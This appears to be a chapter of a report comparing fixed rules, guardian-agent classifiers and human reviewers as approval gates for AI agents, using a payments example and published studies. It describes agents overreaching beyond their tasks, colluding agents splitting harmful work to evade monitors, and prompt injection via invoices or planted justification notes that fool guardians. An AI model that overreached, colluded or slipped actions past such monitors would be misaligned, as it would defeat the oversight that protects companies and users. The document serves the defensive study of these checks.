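AmPermBench has 128 prompts about running and maintaining software systems. In each, the user's aim is clear, but the prompt leaves open which targets the user means, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. An invented example is "remove the old builds" on a server where several teams keep builds.

In these cases, the classifier has to infer consent from a vague request, which Anthropic had already identified as the classifier's main weakness. Anthropic's sample came from everyday work, where many requests are presumably clearer. Ji and colleagues accept that the workloads are so different that the two results don't contradict each other.

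The benchmark also counted edits inside the project, which the classifier never sees and which made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%). In clean-up tasks, the overall miss rate reached 92.9%, because the agent often found the usual command-line tool unavailable and edited the underlying files instead. But unreviewed edits explain only the smaller part of the gap, since the miss rate was 70.3% even for the actions that the classifier did review.

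The false alarm rate makes that result worse. Among the reviewed actions, the classifier stopped 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which actions were harmful. If the classifier had only been too lenient, it would have stopped few harmless actions, and Anthropic could have corrected it by making it stricter.

AmPermBench tested the April 2026 version, and the new model and rules may perform better. Project edits still skip the classifier, except for edits to protected paths. The difference between the two miss rates also shows that users can easily reduce their risk by stating exactly what the agent may change.

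### The same rates at the payments gate

At Anthropic's error rates, a guardian agent checking the payments gate's 1,000 daily requests would, on an average day, stop 4.15 of the 5 harmful ones, miss the other 0.85, and stop 3.98 harmless ones. About half of its stops would be correct.

That share depends heavily on how common harmful payments are. If p is the chance that a payment is harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

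share of stops that are correct = p × (1 − m) ÷ [p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f]

| Harmful payments | Harmful ones stopped per day | Harmless ones stopped per day | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 4.15 | 4.0 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 1% |

In the last row, the guardian is as accurate as before, but 99 of every 100 payments it stops are legitimate. An employee checking the stopped payments would find a harmful one about every 24 working days, after releasing about 96 legitimate ones, and might well approve the harmful one out of habit.

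A guardian can be worth having even if almost all its stops are wrong, depending on how much harmful payments and wrongful refusals cost. If 1 in 20,000 payments is harmful and the average harmful payment costs $2,000, the guardian prevents an average of $83 in losses a day. Its wrongful refusals cost $200 a day, at $50 each, so the result is a net loss. The guardian would pay for itself if the average harmful payment cost more than about $4,800.

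False alarms are less disruptive in coding, where the agent usually finds another way to do the work. When a guardian blocks a legitimate invoice, the payments agent has no other way to pay it, so a person has to release the payment.

With 5 harmful payments a day, the first stage alone would stop about 85 harmless payments and miss an average of 0.33 harmful ones. Adding the second stage saves about $4,030 a day in wrongful refusals but lets through another $1,040 in harmful payments, so it is worthwhile at these figures. If the average harmful payment cost more than about $7,750, the company would do better with the cautious first stage alone.

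False alarms also add up over a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier works. But false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 reviewed actions.

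### What a review of single actions misses

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the payments agent corrects a supplier's bank details on Monday, marks the supplier as verified on Tuesday and pays a routine $900 invoice on Wednesday. A reviewer who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse it.

Both products reduce this problem by showing the reviewer some of the agent's earlier actions. If Claude writes a script and later runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the contents of the script, not just the command that starts it. Auto-review also gets the earlier record, but only when Codex asks to leave the sandbox, and Codex may already have taken several harmful steps by then.

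When a subagent finishes, auto mode's classifier also reviews its full action history before the results return to the main agent. The subagent may have started on a harmless task and then read something that redirected it. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't discard them. The warning can't undo what the subagent has done, but it can prevent the main agent from building on the results.

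In one of OpenAI's tests, on a set called MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1% of action sequences. A sequence counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it. This rate isn't comparable with the 90.3% for single overeager actions, because a longer sequence gives the reviewer more chances to refuse.

Reviewing more actions also gives the reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 0.4% per action, a harmless sequence of 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of triggering at least one. A sequence monitor therefore needs to weigh the steps together, so that changed bank details and a payment two days later count for more as a pair than separately.

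Timing is the other difficulty, because a monitor has the most evidence at the end of a sequence, when it can prevent the least. For payments, the best time to review the history is just before the money leaves, while the earlier steps can still be reversed. The company can restore the old bank details on Wednesday, but it may not be able to recover the $900 once it has been sent.

### Guardians in systems with several agents

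A group of agents can divide a harmful task so that no single agent does anything suspicious. *ORBIT* tested two kinds of guardian against this tactic: a "monitor" that judges each action separately, and a "guardian agent" that also uses the agent's history.

| Attack | No defence | Monitor | Guardian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to browser agents | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| One compromised coding agent | 72% | 12% | 12% |
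| Two colluding coding agents | 30% | 30% | 34% |

The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded. Both defences worked well against harmful requests and a single compromised agent, but neither had a measurable effect on collusion. The intervals for collusion are wide (22% to 48% for the guardian agent), so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Each colluding agent's tool calls can look harmless in isolation. Memory made no measurable difference here. To catch two agents that each do half of something harmful, a guardian would probably have to compare their actions with each other and with the purpose of the whole task.

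The monitor that reduced attacks by compromised agents also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, although the agents recovered by trying again and completed about as many tasks as before. When the researchers raised the monitor's threshold, the false alarms disappeared, but attacks by the compromised agent succeeded 30% of the time instead of 12%. The attacks came from fixed templates, and *ORBIT* acknowledges that this probably makes the defences look better than they are.

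### Harm from what an agent leaves undone

An approval gate can only hold actions that an agent proposes, so it can't catch an agent that fails to do something. The payments agent might get permission to switch off the check for duplicate invoices so that an urgent payment can go through, and then never switch it back on.

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. In one of its cases, a coding agent added a "remember me" option to a backup program. The login worked and the tests passed, but the agent hadn't made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working longer than it should.

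Such omissions seem to be common in coding. Feng and colleagues examined runs on the security benchmark SusVibes in which the model GLM-5.3 had produced working code. They found unfulfilled obligations in 56.9% of these runs and forbidden actions in 30.0%; some runs had both. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

ObligationBench tests whether guardians notice omissions, using 240 records of agents at work. Half the records contain unfulfilled obligations, 339 in all, and half contain none. The best existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49.0% of the unfulfilled obligations, but it also reported one in about 21% of the records that had none. Three models built as guards did far worse, and the best of them found 5.6%. These were small models trained to recognise forbidden content and actions, so their failure isn't surprising, but a company that installed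 one might assume it covered omissions too.

This gets harder as a task goes on. On average, five general-purpose models found 42.8% of obligations when at most four actions followed the first obligation, and 25.5% when more than 16 did.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic examples. It found 57.5% of the obligations and raised false alarms on about 11% of the clean records. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the training examples, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged the answers. This may have favoured ObligationGuard, although two engineers reviewed the labels.

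In a further test, when a coding agent tried to finish a task, a guard model listed what was still missing and the agent could continue working. With ObligationGuard, the share of tasks that the agent completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. A payments gate could also require approval for "task finished", so the guardian could ask for the duplicate check to be switched back on.

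## Rules, guardian agents and people compared

Most published error rates can't show which decider is better, because each decider was judging different test cases. A fairer comparison puts the same actions before several of them. Anthropic did this in August 2026 with its classifier and 1,053 people. In the same month Ting Yan compared three permission designs, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

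### One dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

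The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Even fresh testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the gap. The fall to 5% after 50 prompts may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who got that far may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

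The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had nothing of their own to lose if a folder was wiped in the test environment. The commands were clearly dangerous, which real mistakes often aren't, and in March the classifier had missed 17% of real overeager actions, compared with 11% in this experiment. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

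The result therefore applies to how people ordinarily click through approval prompts, not to careful review. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

### What a person adds behind the classifier

Anthropic published both totals. It also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

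| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that ran a command only if both the classifier and the tester allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the testers would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. The testers alone detected 13.6%.

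The testers added little to the classifier, partly because they caught few commands overall and partly because they tended to miss the same ones. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16, and together they would have stopped 90.5% overall. They actually caught 6 (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands probably looked more innocent than others to both people and the classifier.

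At these rates, a guardian at the payments gate would miss an average of 0.55 harmful payments a day out of five. People who then checked every payment it had passed would catch about 0.03 more a day, worth $57, but their reviews would cost nearly $2,000.

This is calculated from the published counts, and nobody tested the classifier and the reviewer together. Reviewers might check a command even less carefully if they knew a classifier had already approved it, or they might do much better if they saw only a few commands a day.

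### Rules and models miss different things

A second check adds more when it fails on different cases from the first. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of clinical agents at work. A rule-based checker found 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models found 87%, and the two together found 97%. If their errors had been independent, they would have found 96% together, so there was no sign of the overlap seen in Anthropic's experiment.

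*trajectory-judge* (2026) tested eight fixed rules on six types of fault. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule checked the order of the agent's tool calls or its reply to the customer. A language model can notice both types of fault, but it can also overlook a wrong number that a rule would catch every time.

Combining checks reduces misses but adds false alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared a rule engine alone with the same engine plus a language model that reviewed everything the rules hadn't blocked. On the researchers' own test set, adding the model cut the miss rate from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. On an independent set, the miss rate fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and the false alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 4.8%.

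Even with the second set of figures, the model would lose money at the payments gate. It would stop another 0.3 harmful payments a day, saving about $610, and another 27 harmless ones, costing about $1,340 at $50 each. A guardian that runs after rules needs a false alarm rate closer to the 0.4% that Anthropic reported. The researchers suggest using the model only where the rules give no clear answer.

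### A simulated day under three designs

Yan's 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised the same scripted assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. The assigned task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreaches, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group of participants approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

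| Design | Participants | Overreaches blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18 | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10 | 120 s |
| Self-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Nearly all the required actions went ahead under every design. After statistical adjustment, self-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between approving every action and automated review could easily be chance.

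Yan assigned the first participants at random and later recruited more for the rules group only. The randomly assigned participants alone gave a similar result.

The automated design relied on people for every refusal, because its model could only allow an action or escalate it. The model allowed 8 of the 11 required actions and escalated the other 3, along with all 7 overreaches. Participants then approved 46.1% of the overreaches. If the gate had refused everything the model escalated, it would have blocked every overreach, but also three actions the user wanted, including the ride to the airport.

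Seven actions are too few to estimate the model's accuracy, but they show that the 53.9% measures the performance of people who saw only what a model selected, not a guardian's blocking rate. Those people did no better than people who saw everything.

### Why self-written rules blocked less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so the rules alone settled only 46 of the 245 overreaches in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 of them, or 66.8%. People who decided on every action approved only 40.3%.

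That higher approval rate accounts for the whole shortfall. If the rules group had also approved 40.3% of its prompts, the design would have blocked about 61% of overreaches, slightly more than requiring approval for every action did.

It is less clear why people approved more after writing rules. Part of the reason may be that the strictest participants chose "never", which left more lenient ones to answer prompts, but this can't explain the whole difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested. Even if the other four had been asked and all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% among people who decided on everything. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. Participants reported feeling in control under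 all three designs.

Every private-information action that day was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without affecting the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. They couldn't have known which actions would come up, which is the usual difficulty with writing rules in advance.

### Why people did better than Anthropic's testers

People asked to approve every action in Yan's trial blocked 59.6% of overreaches, over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but they had several advantages. Their prompts stated the amount or the recipient in plain language, their only job was to supervise the assistant, and they answered at most 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers had to read a command, and the prompts interrupted their coding.

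The participants had also had a hint, because before the day began Yan asked each of them whether an assistant should, for example, buy an optional pass they hadn't asked for.

The trial's definition of overreach worked against people in this comparison, because it covered any action beyond the task, and such actions aren't always harmful. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have wanted the call. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of overreaching actions.

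Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's trial than in Anthropic's experiment. A study of programmers falls between the two. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six coding tasks each to complete with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects.

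| Study | What people checked | How common bad cases were | Bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | An agent's finished code | 1 task in 3 | 39% |
| Yan, approving every action | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Agents' requests, with four kinds of prompt | 1 in 2 | 45–76% |

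Across the four studies, the catch rate rises with the share of bad cases. The studies used different tasks, so they can't establish a cause, but people plausibly look harder when they keep finding something. Only 1 in 200 requests at the payments gate is harmful, so its reviewers' catch rate is probably closer to the one in the top row than the one in the bottom row.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they review. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of practitioners said they pay close attention to permission requests.

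Time and skill were better predictors of whether participants fixed a defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that wants good human review should therefore choose reviewers who know the work and give them enough time.

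### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. Its safety systems flagged some sessions, and a model rated each of these for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity rating of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

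These sessions involved real projects, which the experiment lacked. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging rate could differ between the two modes. Suppose, for illustration, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 4,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then appear in 63 flagged manual sessions and 96 flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be more harmful despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or total sessions for either mode.

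Users may also choose manual approval for more dangerous work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the manual reviews are better. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are compatible with auto mode being safer, but they add little evidence beyond the experiment.

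### How the deciders differ

Other things besides detection matter at a gate. The entries below generalise from the systems and studies so far, and individual products will differ.

| | Fixed rules | Guardian agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Same request, same result | Good on clear cases, weaker on ambiguous ones | Varies with the person, the prompt and the workload |
| Grasp of context | Only the fields that a rule names | The conversation and earlier actions | Can also know things that nobody wrote down |
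| Speed | Milliseconds | Seconds | 8 to 39 seconds, plus time in the queue |
| Cost per decision | Almost nothing | Low | $2 in the payments example |
| Who answers for an error | Whoever wrote the rule | Whoever deployed it and wrote its policy | The reviewer, if they had a fair chance to catch it |

**Predictability.** Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". In a separate test, Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label tools by their consequences ten times. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of ten difficult ones got different labels for what the tool does. A guardian is thus least consistent on the ambiguous cases that the rules leave to it.

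**Context.** A clerk may remember that a supplier phoned last week about its new bank account, but a guardian can't know about the call if nobody recorded it. A guardian reads more of the record than a hurried clerk will, but doesn't always interpret it well. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers and a model judged the same 208 cases against written policies. The two people agreed almost perfectly and found violations in 20% of cases, while the model found them in 77%. The model missed only 4 violations but wrongly flagged 121 harmless cases, nearly three-quarters of the total. People can judge much more accurately than a model when they have no other work to do at the same time.

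**Speed and cost.** Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software, which tracks where data came from and calls no language model, took a median of 24 milliseconds per check. *Jev-Guard* (2026) timed two guardians at 1.33 and 4.80 seconds per task. The agent finished 51 of 64 normal tasks with the faster guardian and 57 with the slower one, so the extra time may have improved accuracy somewhat. People took about 8 seconds per decision when they approved everything in Yan's trial, and a median of 16 to 39 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' study. Anthropic describes its classifier's cost as a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and has stopped charging most subscribers for it.

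Accountability is the best argument for keeping human approvers, even where they catch fewer errors. When a rule lets a bad payment through, the company can find the line responsible and the person who wrote it. A guardian agent records its verdict, but no person decided that case. The Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article says of his own sessions, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair to someone who checks each production change by hand, but much less fair to a clerk with 200 requests a day, who would be blamed for errors that almost anyone would miss.

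### The order of layers

The cheapest and most predictable check should come first, and the scarcest one last. Before any check, the company should limit what the agent can reach. The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode beats constant approval prompts, but he wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. His reason is that frontier models have proved very good at getting through firewalls when they think their instructions come from a credible source. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* likewise starts from a bounded environment. Within those limits, four layers follow:

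1. **Deny rules** refuse what the company never wants, such as payments to accounts on a fraud list. Neither the agent nor a tired reviewer can talk them round.
2. **Narrow allow rules** release routine actions that are nearly always harmless.
3. **The guardian** judges everything that the rules leave undecided.
4. **A person** decides on a short list of actions, after the guardian has had the chance to refuse them.

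The gate enforces the short list with "ask" rules, which it checks before the allow rules.

Customers in Vorwerck's article use similar arrangements. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands with deny rules and let the classifier judge the rest. One of them switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these stories, so they show how some satisfied customers work but are not evidence of how well auto mode protects them.

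How narrow an allow rule should be depends on what a guardian's check costs. Suppose each check costs 10 cents, the guardian's false alarm rate is 0.4%, and a wrongful refusal costs $50. Checking a harmless payment then costs about 30 cents on average. If a harmful small payment loses $300 on average, a guardian that catches 83% of harmful payments is worth using when more than about 1 small payment in 830 is harmful. An allow rule should cover only payments with a lower risk than that, such as regular amounts to long-standing suppliers whose bank details haven't changed.

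The same reasoning sets the length of the person's list. If m is the guardian's miss rate and r is now the share of those misses that the person catches, human review is worthwhile when

p × m × r × L > c

A guardian makes most human reviews poor value, especially when the reviewers catch few of its misses. Suppose a payment has a 0.5% chance of harm, the guardian misses 11% of harmful payments, and a human review costs $2. A person who catches 80% of the guardian's misses should then review only payments above about $4,500. Without a guardian, the threshold would be $500. A person who catches only 5.2% of the misses, as Anthropic's testers did, should review only payments above about $70,000.

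Some actions belong on the list whatever the formula gives. These include decisions for which the law requires a person. Changes to a supplier's bank details also belong there because they affect every later payment to that supplier, even though they move no money themselves. So do changes to production systems, because one mistake can stop the whole business.

The list can also include cases the guardian can't decide. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the monitoring software returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. The researchers propose sending such cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. A reviewer would have had to examine 8 of the 240 cases, and catching all six violations would have raised detection from 89% to 94%. The reviewer would have good reason to look closely, since three in four of those cases were violations. This depends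 on the software having a complete record of what the agent does. When it had only part of the record and the gate blocked every "unknown", the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell to 76.7%.

Actions that the guardian refuses need more caution, because the person who releases the legitimate payments it stops can also release harmful ones. At Anthropic's March error rates, the guardian stops 4.15 of the five harmful payments a day. If that person approved harmful payments as often as Yan's participants approved the overreaches that the model had escalated, only about 2.2 would stay blocked. The company should therefore require evidence for a release, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

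A short list gives reviewers time for this kind of care. Twenty ten-minute reviews take 200 minutes a day, while the full queue would take more than 33 hours. At $10 per review, the limit for a person who catches 80% of the guardian's misses rises to about $23,000, so the longest reviews should go to the largest payments.

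## The guardian agent as a target

Once a guardian agent decides most requests, an attacker gains a lot by fooling it or taking control of it. The guardian also brings new software, passwords and suppliers into the company. Guardians are a type of guardrail, or safety check. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) counts guardrails among the parts of an agent that add to its attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could get in.

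### What a guardian depends on

| The guardian depends on | If that fails | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The text it reads | Someone else's words lead it to approve a harmful payment or refuse a good one | Show it records that neither the worker agent nor outsiders can write |
| Its model | It misses the same cases as the worker agent, or its error rates change after an update | Add a different kind of check, and retest after every update |
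| Its policy file | It correctly enforces a policy that someone has weakened | Keep the file out of the worker's reach and accept only signed changes |
| Its credentials | A thief can issue approvals in its name | Use a separate account with narrow, short-lived keys |
| Its software supply chain | An attacker's code runs with the guardian's access | Fix the exact version, and test new ones before use |
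| Its availability | Payments stop, or go out unchecked | Fail closed, with a backup for urgent requests |

An attacker who fools the guardian with a forged invoice gets one payment through and has to fool it again for the next. Changing the guardian's policy, stealing its credentials or altering its software affects every payment until somebody notices.

### Why the guardian shares the worker's weakness

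A language model reads its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text. Li and colleagues note that the model can't tell instructions from data, which is why a line hidden in an invoice can redirect the payments agent. A guardian built on a language model has the same weakness, so if it reads the invoice too, the same line might lead it to approve the payment.

An attacker can also reach the guardian through the worker agent, because a redirected worker writes the payment request and may add a false reason for it. Li and colleagues confirmed that the guardians in Claude Code and Codex both receive text written by the worker, and that in Codex this text includes a justification for the request. They chose not to look for inputs that would make either guardian approve something harmful, so their experiment shows that the channel exists but not how often an attack through it would succeed.

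Subagents offer another way to mislead the guardian. The main agent writes the subagent's task, and a guardian watching the subagent sees that task where it would normally see the user's request, so everything in the task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the task when the main agent hands it over, while the classifier can still see the user's own words.

### Hiding text from the guardian

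Auto mode's main protection is that the classifier doesn't see Claude's explanations or tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction for Claude to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, so the instruction can't influence it. The classifier does see a request to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, and can refuse it for that reason alone.

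Hiding source documents from the guardian agent protects it from instructions inside them, and the guardian can still catch an action that looks wrong by itself. But a forged invoice produces a request that looks like any other, and if the invoice is hidden, the guardian cannot notice that it came from an unfamiliar email address.

It would be better to choose the guardian's inputs according to who could have written them. If neither the supplier nor the payments agent can edit the company's supplier record, the guardian can safely read the account number there and compare it with the one in the request.

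In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested the effect of hiding a worker agent's justification for a payment from the monitors reviewing it. The study used synthetic supplier payments and 12 monitors, which paired each of four small models with each of three sources: the invoice email, the supplier's record in the accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Every monitor also saw the worker agent's note justifying the payment. Text planted in that note made models from every family refuse correct payments. When Zanolini hid the note, wrongful refusals fell to within five percentage points of the rate without an attack.

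The notes were much worse at getting fraud approved. No note got its target model to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop that note. In this test, reading the worker's explanation mainly exposed the company to blocked payments.

Even with nothing hidden from them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the planted notes, and Gemini 4 Argon ignored all but one. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 obeyed them, and Zanolini found that a model's size didn't predict its resistance. A company can't assume that a capable guardian can safely be shown everything, but it can test the one it plans to use.

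Hiding material from the guardian doesn't protect the worker agent, which still reads the hostile file. Anthropic accepts that a hijacked worker might also get past the classifier, so it runs a separate probe over tool results and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The probe has to read the hostile text, but it can only add warnings, so an attacker can't get an action approved by fooling it.

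### Tests under attack

Two outside companies have attacked auto mode in tests that Anthropic arranged. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

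That figure combines the attacks Apollo had shared with a set it had withheld. The withheld set is the fairer test because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to it. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on this set also started at 12%, it fell to about 7.8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

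For the second test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Codex's Auto-review, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts. They also ran both products with no guardian.

| Worker model and guardian | Attacks that succeeded with no guardian | Attacks that succeeded with the guardian |
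|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The headline comparison, 0% against 5.83%, is weak evidence of which guardian is better, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% of attacks that succeeded without auto mode amounts to about two in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it stopped about 69% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The test shows that a worker model that resists injection is a strong defence, but it hardly tests auto mode's classifier.

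Several conditions limit the result further:

- Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which excluded the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.
- The attackers had optimised the scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to either guardian.
- OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test, which Anthropic says could change the results.

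A result of 0 in 720 also does not rule out some risk. If the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are not really independent. If only the 72 scenarios are counted, the limit rises to about 4%.

OpenAI's own figures for Auto-review are better. Trębacz and colleagues report that in April the reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. Across all categories, including destructive deletions and altered data, it refused 90.2%, and the researchers judged that most of the additional misses weren't serious. In these tests the reviewer was given each action to judge, while Trajectory Labs measured whether attacks on the whole product succeeded, which could include actions the reviewer never saw.

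OpenAI's red-teamers, both people and AI systems, found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands the user hadn't authorized. The company is fixing those cases but doesn't expect this kind of system to become "a source of deterministic guarantees". A fixed rule gives a narrow guarantee, such as blocking every payment over $1,000 that passes through the gate. With a language model, testers can only measure how often it stops the attacks they have tried, and attackers will look for others.

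### When two checks make the same mistake

If one guardian misses 10% of harmful payments, adding a second that also misses 10% should apparently cut the joint miss rate to 1%. That is true only if their mistakes are independent. If both miss exactly the same payments, the joint miss rate stays at 10%. For two checks with the same miss rate m,

joint miss rate = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

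| Correlation between the misses | Joint miss rate | Harmful payments missed per 100 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 28 |
| 1 | 10% | 50 |

A second guardian is worth having only if its misses are not too strongly correlated with the first's. In the payments example, one guardian with a 10% miss rate lets through an average of half a harmful payment a day, which loses $1,000. An independent second guardian would save $900 of that each day. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would also stop about four more harmless payments a day, costing roughly $200. The saving shrinks as the correlation rises, so above about 0.78 the second guardian loses money even if it costs nothing to run.

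Language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

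The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. For a harmful payment, the only wrong answer is to allow it, so two models that both miss it always match. φ for a payments gate therefore can't be taken from the study, but the results do make it unsafe to assume that the models' errors are independent.

Buying the guardian from another company has limited benefit. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Most of the similarity remained between models that shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

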